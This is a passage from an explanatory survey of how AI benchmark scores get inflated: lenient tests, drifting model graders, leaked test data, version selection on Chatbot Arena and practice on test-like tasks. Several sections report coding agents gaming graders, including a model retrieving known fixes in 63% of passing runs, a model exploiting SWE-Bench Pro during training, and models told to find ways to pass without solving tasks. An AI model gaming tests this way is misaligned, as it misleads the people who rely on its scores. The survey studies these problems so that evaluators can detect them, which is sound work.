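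Lenient tests account for some of these points, because an incomplete fix can pass them. The agents' review found that they were the main flaw in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, while the engineers put the figure at 9.4%. Even if the top model passed all of these tasks, between 3.6 and 5 points would still have to come from tasks with overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions. A model can pass some of those by guessing well, for instance by following the project's conventions when naming a function, or by having memorised the fix. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it noted beside the model's SWE-Bench Pro score that labs had seen evidence of memorisation.

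Some models looked up the answers. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by Cursor, a company that makes coding tools. Cursor found that one version of Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix instead of working one out in 63% of its successful SWE-Bench Pro runs. The model's score dropped sharply when Cursor cut off access to the fixes.

### Wrong patches that pass

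An audit that starts from failures will miss most false acceptances, since a task that accepts bad work looks like an easy task. A random sample avoids this. The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, the LessWrong forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with the help of Claude. In many, the tests barely checked the requested feature. One task called for a way to register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supplied an email address. In another, a test required a wrong answer because the original developers had made a mistake and corrected it only later.

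In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) measured false acceptance on SWE-bench Verified. They checked all 877 passing patches from three coding tools, in three stages.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that a project's developers changed for the original fix, so a patch can break another part of the program unnoticed. An initial check ran all of the developers' tests on the patches that had passed, and on average 7.8% of them failed.

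They then had a language model write new tests to look for differences in behaviour between the tool's patch and the developers' patch, and it found one for 29.6% of the patches. Different behaviour is not necessarily wrong, so in the last stage Wang and colleagues examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. One incorrect patch was meant to stop a geometry program from raising a false alarm about imaginary coordinates. It switched the check off in the situation that the user reported, so the program now accepted coordinates that really were imaginary.

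Extrapolating from the 22 clear cases, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of passing patches were wrong and that this inflated the tools' scores by 6.4 points on average. The estimate is cautious, since the same calculation would give about 31% if all 51 undecided cases were wrong. Those cases could not be decided because the instructions did not say what the program should do. Vague instructions hide wrong patches that pass, and they also cause correct work to fail.

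The errors affected the three tools unequally. LearnByInteract led OpenHands by 7.2 points, but more of its patches behaved differently from the developers' own. Without those patches, its lead would be 2.2 points. The project's maintainers may also turn down a patch that is correct in every respect.

### Satisfying the grader without doing the task

In the cases that Wang and colleagues studied, the tools had mostly tried to fix the problem but fallen short. An agent can also pass through reward hacking, or grader exploitation, which *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, defines as pursuing the measured score without doing the intended engineering work.

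Counting cases requires strict rules for applying the definition. *OWE-Bench* counts an attempt only if the agent takes action and its commands show the purpose. Written reasoning can support a finding but is never required, because some models reveal far more of their reasoning than others. Attempts still count if they failed or the agent later undid them, while false claims of success go into a separate category. Language models read every run, and people checked each counted case against the commands, the instructions and the grader. *OWE-Bench* leaves eleven borderline cases out of the count but publishes them so that others can apply a different rule.

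*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) measured how many tasks are open to exploitation. The researchers took 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks in which agents work through a command line, and told three leading models to look for ways of passing without solving the task. The models could not see the grader's code. They succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. A language model judged which passes were exploits and which were honest solutions, and the researchers found no mistakes when they checked the first 49 of the 409 tasks by hand. The 22% is the share of tasks exploited under deliberate attack, and the share of ordinary runs that exploit a grader could be much lower.

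Benchmark hacking can be common when training rewards it. Adams, Patankar and Martin report in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that a model at the AI company Poolside improved by 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over one weekend, in the middle of reinforcement learning. It reached about 64%, enough to top the leaderboard ahead of much larger models. The team became suspicious because no other benchmark showed the jump, and they traced it to an exploit. A sudden gain on one test alone is a good reason to read the successful runs before reporting the score.

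Benchmark makers can also build a check into the test. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a written specification and visible tests that try each feature separately. It keeps back a second set of tests that combine the same features as a real user would. An agent that built what the specification describes should do well on both sets, while one that worked only towards the visible tests should do worse on the second.

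DeepSWE addresses several of these weaknesses. Epoch AI explains that its makers wrote 113 new tasks instead of collecting old fixes, and never contributed the solutions to the public projects. Hand-written graders check what the program does, regardless of how the code does it, and agents work without internet access. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents because some models had copied known solutions. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. The swap changed the abilities tested as well as the grading, so exploitation may not explain the whole change in scores.

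### Rescoring after an audit

Deleting flawed tasks biases the score upward if the auditor has looked only at failures. Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 tasks, and the auditor deletes 50 flawed tasks that it failed. Its score rises from 80% to 89%. If 50 of its passes should have been failures, the correct score is 350 out of 450, or 78%. An auditor should therefore sample both passes and failures, and decide whether a task is flawed without considering which models passed it.

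Others can repeat the correction only if they know which tasks the auditor rejected. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI published the findings of both its 2026 audits but not its verdict on each task. He argues that every leaderboard should be published with an audit trail that includes the results of manual review, the hidden requirements in the tests, the checks for leaked answers, and a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark. He wants the same for companies' internal benchmarks, which outsiders cannot examine. A revised version of the test, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), followed in October.

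### When the grader is a model

Benchmarks for image generators use other models as graders because software tests cannot determine whether a picture shows "a suitcase under a table". These graders can become less accurate even if no one changes them.

GenEval, from 2023, has 553 short prompts that test whether an image generator gets objects, colours, counts and positions right. Its grader looks for the requested objects with a detector trained on ordinary photographs, and uses a second model to identify colours. When GenEval came out, the grader agreed with people on 83% of images, and on 91% of those where the people were unanimous. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with eight image generators released over three years. Three people judged each image, making more than 23,000 judgements in all. The table shows the percentage of images the grader accepted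 and the percentage the people accepted, for six of the generators from older to newer.

| Image generator | GenEval's grader | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

For the oldest generators, the grader's score is within about three points of the human score. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, it is 17.7 points too low, so the grader rejected at least 19% of the correct images. The grader also ranked Gemini behind Qwen-Image and Bagel, while people ranked it first. Papers in this field often report gains of two or three points over earlier models, which is far less than this error.

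As image generators improved, their images looked less and less like those on which the grader had proved reliable. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. The grader, an object detector, had learned to identify dining tables from photographs that usually show them from above, with chairs or people around them. It recognised a table generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 but labelled one generated by Bagel as a bench.

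The drift also hid saturation. Many recent generators expand a short prompt into a detailed description before producing an image. When the four newest generators used such descriptions, people accepted at least 94.8% of the images from each, but the automatic scores ranged from about 80% to 87%, making it look as though there was still plenty of room for improvement.

For their replacement benchmark, Kamath and colleagues split each prompt into its basic parts. "Three pink pigs" has a count, a colour and an object. A newer model that answers questions about images gives the probability that each part is right, and the grader combines the N probabilities into their geometric mean:

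(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N).

If two parts get 0.95 and the third gets 0.10, the ordinary average is 0.67 but the geometric mean is 0.45, so one clear mistake lowers the image's score more with the geometric mean. When one correct and one incorrect image are picked at random, this method scores the correct one higher 94.5% of the time. Asking the same model a single question about the whole prompt does so 92.4% of the time.

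The team also compared three graders released between August 2024 and September 2025. When asked the single question, each agreed well with people on images from generators older than itself, but less well on images from newer ones. Splitting the prompt reduced this decline, though Kamath and colleagues warn that larger changes in the images could bring it back. The new scores are also inaccurate in absolute terms. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image received 44.6, while people found only 31% of its images correct in every part. Part of the gap arises because the geometric mean gives partial credit and the people gave none.

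Later work also found the old GenEval grader too strict. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for controlling image generators, re-examined 227 of its images that the grader had rejected, and GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them correct. But a more recent grader may simply be more generous. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) compared several model graders with people's answers to 1,810 yes-or-no questions about images and found that the weaker graders answered yes too often.

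An evaluator who relies on a model grader should therefore have people label a sample of outputs from each new generation of models, including outputs the grader accepted, and report the two error rates separately. Kamath and colleagues also recommend graders whose files are public. A company can alter or withdraw a closed model at any time, and nobody can then reproduce the earlier scores.

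## Testing for leaked questions and answers

A benchmark with a sound task and an accurate grader still gives an inflated score if the model was trained on the answers. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in training data, is hard to prove because most developers keep that data private.

### How test questions reach training data

In the simplest kind of leak, benchmark makers post their files online and developers copy them while collecting web pages for training. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose makers publish that data. They found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the part used for reinforcement learning. The Olmo team, which had reported ZebraLogic scores,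 has since corrected the mistake.

Other routes are harder to trace. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that people soon repost new questions in other repositories and on forums. Teachers and bloggers work through the answers, often rewording the problem completely. Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is text written by another model. If that model has seen a benchmark, the text can include the benchmark's questions or solution steps, so even a test with restricted access can leak this way.

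Spiesberger and colleagues also looked for training items that are worded differently from a test question but would teach a model to solve it. They used numerical representations of meaning to find the closest candidates and had a language model judge them. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one such item, as did 76% of the problems in a test set from the programming site CodeForces. Many of these items may not have come from the benchmarks. For example, one MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which any programming course might set.

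### Searching the training data

Developers mostly look for leaks by text overlap, discarding any training document that shares a long enough run of text with a test question. OpenAI looked for runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied these rules and several other published procedures to the equivalents they had found, no single procedure removed more than 6.5% of them. Together, the procedures removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. Outsiders can rarely use this method because they don't have the training data.

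Some benchmark makers add a marker string, a long random sequence of characters, to each of their files. Developers can then exclude any document containing it from their training data, and outsiders can test a finished model by asking it to complete the string. If the model succeeds, it has trained on a document containing the string, though perhaps not on the questions. A model that fails may still have seen the questions, because people who copy or rewrite them usually omit the string.

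Finding a copy also doesn't show that it raised the score. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with a known number of copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Up to about ten copies made little difference, but at around 100 the scores jumped. Further training on fresh text weakened the effect. The larger models in the study gained more from the same number of copies, and even the largest had only 344 million parameters, so the threshold of 100 doesn't carry over to commercial models.

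### Asking the model to complete a text

An outsider can give a model the beginning of a test question and see whether the model completes it word for word. OpenAI's memory probe of SWE-bench Verified used a more elaborate version of this test. A long exact match is strong evidence that the model has seen the question, but a model can benefit from text it cannot recite, and later training often makes models less likely to recite text.

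Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) devised a more sensitive test in *Uncovering the Tells*. They ask a model to predict the next word at selected points in a text, once with only the preceding text and once with passages from the same collection added before it. The added passages usually improve the predictions if the text is new to the model and tend to worsen them if the model has memorised it. With one patent from a small open model's training data, the passages corrected 2 predictions and spoiled 11, whereas with a patent from 2025 they corrected 10 and spoiled 1.

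In tests on 11 open models, the probe gave a higher score about 95% of the time to a collection the model had been trained on than to one it hadn't. Checking for verbatim continuation was right 73% of the time, and random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The probe worked much less well on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as an assistant would instead of continuing the text, so Lau and colleagues call those results unreliable. For Kimi-K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, texts they had probably seen scored close to texts from 2026. MMLU has been online for years, yet it scored no higher than the 2026 texts on any of the five models.

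This doesn't rule out leaked questions or answers in the models' training data. When a model already predicts most words correctly, the added passages can change few predictions, so the probe becomes less sensitive as models improve. The probe also works only if users can write the start of the model's reply, which some companies no longer allow.

### Comparing old, new and reworded questions

Other methods compare scores. A model cannot have trained on questions written after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends, so a lower score on later questions may mean that earlier ones leaked. But the later questions may be harder or cover different subjects, and some companies don't publish their cutoffs. New questions are also scarce. Lau and colleagues had only 25 problems from the 2026 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition. For a model that solves 80% of such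 problems, the standard error on 25 problems is eight percentage points, so only a very large drop would be distinguishable from chance.

Rewording existing questions can expose contamination without the wait for new ones. In experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, models that had trained on as many as 316 copies of the MATH benchmark scored about zero when the team changed either the wording or the numbers. Adding randomness to the models' choice of words also lowered scores, by about half for lightly contaminated models and by a factor of up to 40 for heavily contaminated ones, because one wrong word could keep a model from correctly reciting the rest of a memorized solution.

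Those models had almost no mathematical ability, so memorisation was the only plausible explanation for the drop. A capable model's score may also drop because the reworded questions are harder, or because the model is brittle, meaning it can solve the problem but fails when irrelevant details change.

The control that separates these explanations is a comparable model that has never seen the original questions. The evaluator gives both models both versions and computes

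(exposed model's drop) − (unexposed model's drop).

If the exposed model falls from 80% to 70% and the unexposed one from 74% to 68%, exposure accounts for about 4 points of the exposed model's 10-point drop. Harder questions should lower both scores, as should brittleness if the models are equally brittle. Equal brittleness is doubtful when one model is much stronger than the other.

Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, avoided the assumption by training both models in each comparison. The experiment used 2,048 short programming tasks, half in SQL and half in Python, each with four possible answers. A private list determined which answer was right, so a model could not work it out by skill alone. For each language, Singh trained two copies of each of two open models, giving one copy the answers to half of that language's tasks and the other copy the answers to the rest. For every task, one copy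 had therefore seen the answer and the other had not.

The unexposed copies scored about 25%, the same as guessing. Exposure added 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the programming language. It still added 3.2 to 10.3 points when the tasks were reworded.

A steady score on reworded questions therefore doesn't prove that the test hasn't leaked. The two experiments probably disagree because the models had memorised different things. Schaeffer's models had to recite long solutions, whereas Singh's only had to link a code in the task with one of four answers, and the rewording preserved that link. Multiple-choice benchmarks are closer to Singh's case, but the size of the gains doesn't carry over to them because a model can also answer real questions by skill.

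### A fresh test of school mathematics

In 2024 the data company Scale AI built GSM1k, a new version of the GSM8K set of grade-school word problems (Zhang, Da and colleagues, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*). Paid writers produced its 1,205 problems without help from language models, matching the number of steps and the size of the answers in the originals.

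The team then checked that the two sets were equally hard. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Another group solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes. The team also tested models that predate GSM8K and so could not have been trained on it, but this control was weak. GPT-2, for example, solved less than 1% of either set, so its score could hardly have dropped on the new problems.

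An early version of the paper reported drops of up to 13 points, with the Phi and Mistral families affected at almost every size. Later papers still quote that figure, but the largest drop in the final version is 8 points. The table gives six models' scores in percent and their drops in percentage points. The last column comes from a second run with different example problems and a different answer format in the prompt. Some drops differ by 0.1 from the gap between the displayed scores because of rounding.

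| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop | Drop with second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B RL | 18.7 | 21.7 | −3.1 | 6.4 |

With the standard prompt, the leading models of the time showed little or no drop on the new problems. GPT-4o scored 93.1% on the old problems and 92.9% on the new ones, and Claude 3 Opus did 2.2 points better on the new ones. But the result could depend on the prompt. DeepSeek-Math also did better on the new problems with the standard prompt, but the second prompt raised its GSM8K score from 18.7% to 76%, and it then did 6.4 points worse on the new problems than on GSM8K. An evaluator should therefore make sure that the prompt brings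 out a model's ability before interpreting the gap.

Leaked questions explain only part of the drops. If they were the whole cause, the models that assigned GSM8K's text the highest probability should have had the largest drops, but the rank correlation between probability and drop was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd, a version of Mistral, fell by 7.2 points although it assigned the text a relatively low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training on synthetic data exposed it to the reasoning steps without the questions. The training data of the Llemma models did contain a few GSM8K problems, but they showed almost no drop. Developers may also have trained on similar problems, or released whichever version of a model scored best on GSM8K.

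The good result for leading models doesn't show that they had never seen the questions. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that strong models had learned to solve such problems anyway. In later probes of frontier models, OpenAI found that they had memorised some software fixes, while Lau and colleagues could not determine whether they had seen the MMLU questions.

### Two audits without an unexposed control

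Two studies from March 2026 report widespread signs of contamination, but neither tested a model or a set of questions known to be clean.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, ran three experiments on six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B. They first searched the web for 513 MMLU questions, nine from each subject. They flagged a question if the search results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences, and 13.8% of the questions met both conditions. In philosophy 66.7% did, but that is only six of nine questions.

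They calculated an "estimated performance gain" of about four points by multiplying the reported accuracy (0.74) by the flagged share (0.138) and a fixed factor of 0.4. They did not measure the gain, and the calculation would give the same result even if no model had memorised anything.

Next, GPT-4o rewrote 100 other MMLU questions to describe key people and things indirectly instead of naming them. Average accuracy fell 7 points, from 61.5% to 54.5%. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B each lost 14.6 points, while GPT-4o itself gained 0.6. Indirect descriptions require an extra step of inference, so accuracy may have fallen because the questions became harder. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because the study's breakdown by subject should cover the same answers but gives an average drop of 11.5 points.

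In the third experiment, the models had to restore either a missing wrong option or a missing word from the question. They succeeded at one or the other for 72.5% of the questions on average. Reddy M and Karmakar compare this with random guessing, which would rarely succeed, but a model can often infer what is missing. If three options are 10, 20 and 40 metres, the fourth may well be 30 metres. An option also counted as restored if half its words matched, so getting only "metres" right could be enough. A better baseline would be the success rate on questions written after the models were trained.

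DeepSeek-R1's scores look like the result of a technical fault. The model got 29% on four-option questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing. In the third experiment it never restored a missing option or word exactly, yet it had the highest rate of partial matches. Reddy M and Karmakar interpret this as a distinct kind of memorisation, but the same pattern would appear if the grader had treated the model's long reasoning as its answer.

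Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, tested whether models answer questions better when noise is added. Each of 12 models received 100 multiple-choice questions only through other copies of itself. In the clean condition, one copy passed on the full question. In the noisy conditions, one to nine copies each deleted parts of the question, reworded the rest and added irrelevant material, and the answering model saw their combined output. Song and colleagues argue that noise should improve a model's answers only if the fragments trigger a memory of the original question.

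Five of the 12 models scored above their clean score with one noisy copy, and ten did so with eight copies. Qwen3-Next-80B scored above its clean score in all nine noisy conditions, by up to seven points, while DeepSeek-Chat did so in only one. With nine copies, 180 answers across all the models changed from wrong to right and 116 changed from right to wrong.

However, extra copies can help even a model that has no memory of the test, because one copy may keep what another deletes. Some of the runs also appear to have failed. Qwen3.5-35B had the largest gain in the study, from 16% in the clean condition to 42% with nine noisy copies, but it scored exactly 0% with six, seven and eight copies. Qwen3.5-122B had five such runs. Random guessing would almost certainly get at least one of 100 multiple-choice questions right. These two models account for 37 of the 64 net corrections with nine copies.

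Each model's nine noisy scores were also compared with a single clean run, so if that run scored low by chance, noise could seem to help in all nine comparisons. Repeating the procedure on questions that no model has seen would show how often noise raises scores when models can't have memorized the answers.

### Renewed, private and sealed tests

Benchmark makers can replace their questions regularly, as LiveBench does by drawing on recent sources. This gives questions less time to leak, but someone has to keep writing new ones of matching difficulty. GSM1k, which tests only school arithmetic, cost about $180,000 in pay for writing, checking and comparison experiments, or roughly $150 per problem.

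New questions in a familiar style can give inflated scores. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems built around short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, including the one the model had not seen. When duplicates made up four in every 10,000 training items, a rate based on what the team had found in Olmo's data, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 or 11 points.

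A private test prevents open copying, but outsiders cannot check it for faulty tasks, and it can still saturate. To test a model that runs on a company's own servers, the evaluator has to send the company the questions. Zhang and colleagues held some finished problems back from GSM1k in case this caused a leak, and they committed to publishing the whole set by the end of 2025. Secrecy also doesn't stop companies from testing many versions and reporting the best. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers, and where companies tried up to 27 private versions of a model before releasing one.

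Cruz and Aji propose a sealed exam, modelled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Organisers would announce the rules, budgets and scoring in advance but keep the tasks secret, including their types. They would store the tasks in an encrypted file and publish its hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. Developers would submit a finished model, or commit to a fixed version, before seeing any task. The organisers would run every model with the same software and then publish the tasks and the code.

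This would prevent developers from preparing for particular tasks, though a task writer could still invent a problem that already exists online. A company that runs its model on its own servers could also change the model during the exam, so Cruz and Aji would report such models separately from those the organisers run.

The exam would need trusted organisers and clear rules on conflicts of interest. It would also need skilled task writers, and the simplest rule would bar them from entering a model in the same round. Publishing the tasks after each exam would mean writing a new set for the next. With only a few tasks, the ranking could depend on which abilities the committee happened to include. Cruz and Aji have not yet run a pilot.

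## Separating practice at the test from ability

Developers can prepare a model for a test without using leaked questions, by training it on tasks of the same type or format. This practice may raise the score without a matching gain in ability, an effect called task familiarity. Searching the training data for copies of the test won't detect it.

### How models get practice without the answers

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, consider such preparation acceptable, or at least unavoidable, unlike training on the test's own questions. Developers began to describe it in their technical reports in late 2023. The makers of Qwen and Olmo 1.7 added instructions and answers to the first stage of training, which had traditionally used ordinary text. The makers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their training text to look like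 question answering. Google and Meta chose the mix of training data for Gemma and Llama 3 by checking how candidate mixes affected benchmark scores, which can favour test-like text even unintentionally.

Developers can also automate the choice of pretraining data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark examples. Developers train a small classifier to recognise the top tenth, then train the language model on the 10% of text that the classifier scores highest, which need not contain any test questions.

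Reinforcement learning makes training even more like testing, because both need a task, a working environment and an automatic grader. Kapoor and colleagues point out that Harbor, a leading platform for running evaluations, is also a training platform. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for skills such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel.

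Careful developers check these environments for test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items, including those from Terminal-Bench, to find shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. This comparison guards against reused problems, but it doesn't measure how much a model gains from practicing on 1,535 tasks of the same general kind.

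Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs SSI, thinks such practice may explain why models did so well on evaluations while their economic impact lagged. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview from November 2025, he suggests that researchers want good results on release day and so take ideas for training environments from the tests, perhaps without meaning to. He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. He expects the second to have the better career and thinks models resemble the first.

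This is Sutskever's opinion, based partly on what he had heard about other companies. It also assumes that models generalise poorly, since a model that generalised well would carry its practice over to other work. He offered another possible explanation, that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded. The experiments below test the narrower claim that differences in practice explain some of the differences between models' scores.

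### Submitting the best of many versions

A developer can also raise a score without further training, by testing many versions of a model and publishing the best result. The main example is the voting site Chatbot Arena, where each voter enters a prompt and compares answers from two unnamed models. The votes produce ratings on an Elo-like scale, on which a model with a 50-point lead wins about 57% of the time.

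In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected data on two million of these comparisons. Between January and March 2025, they found 27 private versions from Meta, all in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. The conference version of the paper adds that Meta then made one model public, which ranked second.

Picking the highest score inflates it even if all the versions are equally good. Each measured rating is the true rating plus a random error, and the highest of N ratings probably had a lucky error. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard error s, the winner's rating is too high on average by

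s × e(N),

where e(N) is about 0.56 for two versions, 1.5 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, s is about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical versions would appear about 14 points too good.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the site by submitting two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. Chance alone produces a gap that large about a quarter of the time, so a developer who can discard the lower score has an advantage. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so the second version was probably better at winning votes, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

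LMArena, which operates the site, disputed much of the study. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it says that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, under a policy public since March 2024. It estimates that selection adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the rough calculation above. Singh and colleagues had found a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions in their simulation, though a summary box in their paper still gives 100 points from ten.

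The two sides were mostly measuring different things. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operator's technical note, objects that the simulation mixes lucky scores with real differences between versions, and that finding the best version is part of a benchmark's purpose. A 50-point gain from 20 versions would require a standard deviation of about 27 points in their scores. Singh and colleagues chose the spread themselves, and outsiders can't check it against the companies' private results.

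Votes cast after a developer chooses which version to release can remove the luck from that version's rating. If a rating based on 3,000 votes is 11 points too high, another 3,000 votes should cut the error to about 5.5. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the released model's rating as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. But if the model also had 2,000 votes from before release, half of the error would remain when LMArena removed the label. Discarding the earlier votes would remove this error completely.

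Fresh votes cannot correct the score of a model version that is better at pleasing these voters but no better at anything else. Willison (2025) quotes the operator as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised for human preference. The operator then added the version that the public could download. In a later post, Willison noted that the site's voters tend to favour bulleted lists and answers of certain lengths.

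Training on the site's data has a similarly narrow effect. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of examples, keeping the total amount of training fixed. Raising the share from Chatbot Arena from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a model as judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the live site. That objection is fair, but the experiment still shows that practice can raise a score on one kind of test much more than on others.

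Both sides had an interest in the dispute. Several members of the research team worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the site. The team's main remedy is to publish the score of every version tested and limit developers to perhaps three private versions at a time, which would help whichever estimate is right. The sealed exam that Cruz and Aji propose is stricter and accepts only one frozen submission.

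### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues take a different approach to unequal practice, in which an evaluator can give every model the same training for a task and then compare their scores. They liken this to altitude training. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which lies at 2,340 metres. The organisers didn't ban such training, and other athletes took it up.

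To see what this would change, the team tested 56 models that had not been through fine-tuning, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They split the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after it. Newer models often use more computing power, so the team fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in training, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. Accuracy stays at r until log C reaches the threshold c, and then rises in a straight line with slope α. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power.

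The newer models' lead over older ones was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, and 19.1 on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems. The team then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same material, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before the MMLU test and about 600,000 mathematics problems before the GSM8K test. Both gaps shrank to about half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Older models gained the most, and some improved from the level of random guessing.

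The result might have come from a quirk of the fine-tuning, so the team tried to create the same lead deliberately. They fine-tuned copies of the older models, which then led the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. After the team trained both groups further on the task, the gaps fell to 0.6 points.

Changing the question format gave even better evidence. In the usual MMLU format, the model is given four lettered options and picks one. In the alternative, cloze evaluation, it is given only the question, and the evaluator takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. The team used both formats for MMLU, ARC Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (common sense). The table shows the gap between newer and older models in percentage points.

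| Test | Cloze format | Lettered options | Lettered options, after the same training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The newer models had a clear lead only when the questions had lettered options, which suggests that they were better at answering multiple-choice questions but didn't know more. Leaked answers are an unlikely explanation, because they would have had to help on three tests in one format and hardly at all in the other.

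It is less clear for GSM8K than for MMLU whether the newer models' extra training gave them practice at the test or real ability. Multiple-choice questions from other tests, many of them on reading comprehension, can't teach a model much of the law or medicine that MMLU asks about, but 600,000 mathematics problems may well teach it some mathematics. The older models could have caught up on GSM8K by learning an ability that the newer ones already had, and their scores after fine-tuning would look the same as if they had only needed to learn the format. In either case, the study supports the conclusion that extra training explains the newer models' lead.

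Newer models can also improve in other ways even when they score the same as older models trained with equal computing power. Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B after training with a similar amount of computing power, but it has almost nine times fewer parameters, so it takes much less computing power to run.

### Whether the rankings agree after practice

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they fine-tuned every model on up to 50,000 of the benchmark's own training examples. They tried three settings, kept the one that worked best on a separate set of questions, and then ran the test. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

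They used Kendall's τ to measure how similarly two benchmarks ranked the models. If no models tie, τ is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Average τ rose from 0.52 without the extra training to 0.76 with it, which corresponds to an increase from 76% to 88% in the share of model pairs put in the same order. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

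Even tests of the same subject had often ranked models differently. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84. Natural Questions Open, a test of factual questions, had been an outlier, and its average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. In a short account of the work, Zhang (2026) notes that a company choosing a model by its MMLU score might have picked a different one by its ARC Challenge score.

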